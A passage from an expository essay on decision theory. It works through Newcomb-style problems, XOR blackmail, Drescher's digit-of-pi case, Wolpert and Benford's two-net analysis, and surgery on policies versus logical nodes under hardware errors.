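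The simulation argument is less convincing for predictors that don't simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that will act exactly as it does, even if that thing exists only in the predictor's mind. They prove that for a wide range of problems, an agent can treat dependence on its policy as if it came from simulations, and that the policies causal decision theory allows then include the one that is best in advance. This result requires the dependence to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the probabilities of the agent's actions never makes the prediction jump. In some problems where the dependence isn't continuous, no reasonable way of assigning probabilities to being in a simulation always works.

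The dot on the forehead is an even harder case, because a dot doesn't deliberate or act, and an agent that wonders whether it might be the dot is confused. A being that predicts from the agent's DNA at birth poses the same difficulty. Cooper and colleagues note that in that case ordinary CDT recommends two-boxing from any point of view after the birth.

### XOR blackmail

Some problems test whether an agent leaves out arrows that should not be there. One is XOR blackmail, Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the scandal problem from Soares and Fallenstein, with termites in place of the scandal. Termites would cost the agent $1,000,000. The honest predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000 if either the house has termites or the agent will pay, but not both. This condition is an "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives the problem its name. The agent receives the letter.

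An agent that conditions on the letter and its act pays, as it did in the scandal version. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the agent pays even if it knows that it will, so self-knowledge doesn't help here as it could in the smoking lesion problem. Anyone who can predict the agent can reliably take its money by sending it expensive good news.

In the causal graph, the termites influence the letter and the size of the loss, and nothing about the agent influences the termites. Let p be the probability of termites given that the letter has arrived. Intervening on the act leaves p unchanged, so the expected loss is $1,000,000p if the agent refuses and $1,000 more if it pays.

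Surgery on Π or L also affects the letter, because the letter depends on the predictor's forecast, which depends on the agent's policy. The policy therefore determines whether the letter comes when the house is sound or when it is infested, but it doesn't change the probability of termites. As with the scandal, a policy of paying only adds the payments to the expected loss, so an agent using any of the three surgeries refuses to pay. With surgery on Π or L, the agent reaches this result only if it compares policies without first conditioning on the letter.

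### A digit in place of the termites

The arrow to the termites is easy to leave out because they are in the house before the agent hears of them. For an agent that sets L, whether to include an arrow is less clear when the other fact is also the result of a computation. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), by Gary Drescher, begins from Yudkowsky's rule that surgery on L also changes every computation that depends on the agent's own. Applying this rule requires an account of what it means for one computation to depend on another.

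Suppose the boxes are transparent, and the being fills the second box if either the agent would one-box on seeing it full or a certain remote digit of pi is zero, but not both. Nobody can compute the digit in time, so the agent gives it a 10% chance of being zero. The agent sees the million.

It can now infer from its own choice that the digit is zero if it two-boxes and not zero if it one-boxes. If it takes this inference to mean that the digit depends on L, then when it supposes that its computation outputs "both boxes", it changes the prediction and the digit together, and the box stays full. Two-boxing then looks $1,000 better. But an agent that reasons this way finds a full box only when the digit really is zero, so its expected winnings are 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. An agent that holds the digit fixed one-boxes on seeing the million. If it takes both boxes when the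 second is empty, its expected winnings are 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100.

An updateless agent avoids the mistake because its choice and the digit are independent until it conditions on the full box. A TDT agent could also avoid it by having no arrow from L to the digit. But it can't justify leaving out the arrow on the grounds that the digit came first, because neither the digit nor L occurs at a particular time. It also can't claim that inference never justifies an arrow, because the argument for L began with an engineer who inferred one calculator's display from another's. TDT therefore needs a rule for which inferences justify an arrow. The updateless agent needs one too if it can prove connections between computations before it observes anything.

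### Two verdicts and two nets

If different arrows justify different choices, perhaps the quarrel over Newcomb's problem is only a disagreement about the graph. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that it is. (Benford worked with Newcomb, who told him that he would just take the one box, since there was no point in fighting a God-like being.) Their nets have two variables, the choice A and the prediction P, and there are two ways to write the joint distribution:

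Pr(A, P) = Pr(P | A) × Pr(A)

Pr(A, P) = Pr(A | P) × Pr(P)

A reasoner called Fearful uses the first, in which the being fixes its accuracy, Pr(P | A), and the agent picks Pr(A). The agent should then one-box. A reasoner called Realist uses the second, in which the being fixes Pr(P) and the agent picks Pr(A | P). Because the agent can't see the prediction, Pr(A | P) must be the same for both predictions, and the agent should two-box.

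Wolpert and Benford prove that an agent cannot play both games at once. The conflict is easy to see from Realist's assumption that the choice is independent of the prediction. The being's accuracy about one-boxers is then just the probability that it predicts one box, and its accuracy about two-boxers is the probability that it predicts both, so the two accuracies add up to 1. But if the being is right 99% of the time about each group, they add up to 1.98. The conflict disappears only if the agent is certain to choose one way, or if the being does no better than a coin flip. Wolpert and Benford conclude that near-perfect accuracy is a distraction and that Newcomb's question has no answer until the agent's game is specified.

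They also observe that the mathematics doesn't require the prediction to come first. The being could make its "prediction" after the choice, or even watch the agent choose. Realist would then be assuming that he can hide his choice from an observer who is known to see it, which makes his assumption look much worse.

Neal objects that the second game leaves out the being's having some skill at prediction, which defines the problem. A two-boxer believes that the choice and the prediction are correlated and that neither causes the other, and these beliefs are compatible. In the net with a common cause, conditioning gives Fearful's probabilities and surgery on A gives Realist's, so a single net yields both without contradiction. The proof therefore refutes only someone who claims that the actual choices are independent of the predictions. Wolpert and Benford are still right that the story leaves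 open what the agent gets to set. However, they use only two variables, so they can't include Π or L, the alternatives most one-boxers of this kind would choose.

### Finding the arrows

MacDermott and colleagues describe a trial for policy surgery that assigns decision rules to agents at random. This trial can settle part of the question by showing whether the being reads the agents' dots. If the being scans the agents after they receive their new rules, it stays 99% accurate. If it reads their dots, its accuracy drops to about 50%, because the dots have nothing to do with the new rules.

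But the trial can't identify the arrows that matter only to an agent that sets L. Suppose a being has no physical link to the agent but runs the agent's original algorithm. Installing a new rule in the agent leaves the being's calculation unchanged, so its accuracy also drops to 50%. The trial therefore can't distinguish it from the dot-reader, although surgery on L gives opposite advice in the two cases. How to learn the effects of logical interventions is an open problem for FDT, and MacDermott and colleagues think solving it would take something like a formal theory of logical causality.

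The inspection test from the calculator example can distinguish the two beings. Someone who knows the colour of the dot has no further reason to expect the dot-reader's prediction to match the agent's choice. But someone who has fully inspected both the agent and the being that runs the agent's algorithm still expects a match. The test doesn't show how much this second being's answer would change if its program only resembled the agent's.

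This raises the question of when two algorithms are the same. The formula in Yudkowsky and Soares labels its node with the agent's entire probability distribution and graph. In their version of the smoking lesion, an agent that enjoys smoking and one that slightly dislikes it have separate nodes, so setting one does not set the other. By that standard, hardly any two people run the same algorithm, and whoever draws the graph has to use judgement to add arrows between similar nodes.

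The question may have no usable answer even for exact matches. The commenter on *Decision theory* wanted to do without the abstract computation partly because no general procedure can tell whether two programs give the same results for the same inputs. But an agent only needs to know whether one particular predictor will give the same answer to one particular problem, and it can often work that out.

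MacAskill objects that no fact about the machines themselves settles whether they run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show the same numbers as ours, but with a minus sign exactly where ours has none. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same thing abroad as it does here, but the same function in different notation if it means the opposite. A defender of FDT can answer that notation does not matter, because the two displays vary together on either reading, and the agent needs to know only what varies with its output. That seems right for the calculators, but it replaces the question of which algorithms are the same with the question of what would change if an algorithm's output were different. Answering that question requires a supposition contrary to logic, and no one has yet explained how to reason from one.

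### Hardware errors

So far, we have assumed that an agent that sets L knows which computation it runs. Another commenter on *Decision theory* asked what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in the agent's hardware, so that it no longer computes what it thinks it computes.

If the error affects only the final act, the ordinary graph can represent it. Every variable in Pearl's models has its own source of random disturbance, so A can sometimes fail to match L. Suppose this happens 1% of the time and the being, which can't foresee such errors, predicts L correctly 99% of the time. Then "one box" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, and "both boxes" is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, so the agent still one-boxes.

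The commenter was worried about a different sort of error, one that changes the computation the agent uses to decide. The being has modelled algorithm 1A, but the cosmic ray has made the agent run 1B instead. The commenter first suggested adding a node for the physical process that selects which algorithm runs, and performing the surgery there. Another commenter pointed out that this would cut the link between the agent's choice and the being's prediction, so the agent would two-box.

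They then arrived at the idea of performing surgery while being uncertain which node one is operating on. The agent sets each candidate node in turn and weights the results by the probability that this is the node it really controls:

Value of a = Σ Pr(the agent runs algorithm k) × E[U | do(Lₖ = a)]

Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it runs 1A. If it does, one-boxing is $979,000 better than two-boxing. If it runs 1B, the prediction doesn't depend on its output and one-boxing is $1,000 worse. The average advantage of one-boxing is 0.99 × $979,000 − 0.01 × $1,000 = $969,200. The agent would two-box only if its probability of running 1A fell below about 0.00102, the same threshold as for the being that usually reads the dot and otherwise runs the algorithm with 99% accuracy. The two problems are equivalent for this agent because in both it is unsure whether its output is connected to the box.

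One could extend the average to A, Π and L themselves. An agent that gave 1% weight to L and 99% to A would one-box, because one-boxing would have an average advantage of 0.01 × $979,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $8,800. But this changes the meaning of the weights. An engineer could check whether a machine runs 1A or 1B, since that is a fact about its hardware, but inspecting the machine would not show whether it ought to evaluate its options by setting its act or its algorithm's output. The agent would therefore have to get those weights from somewhere other than its evidence about the world.
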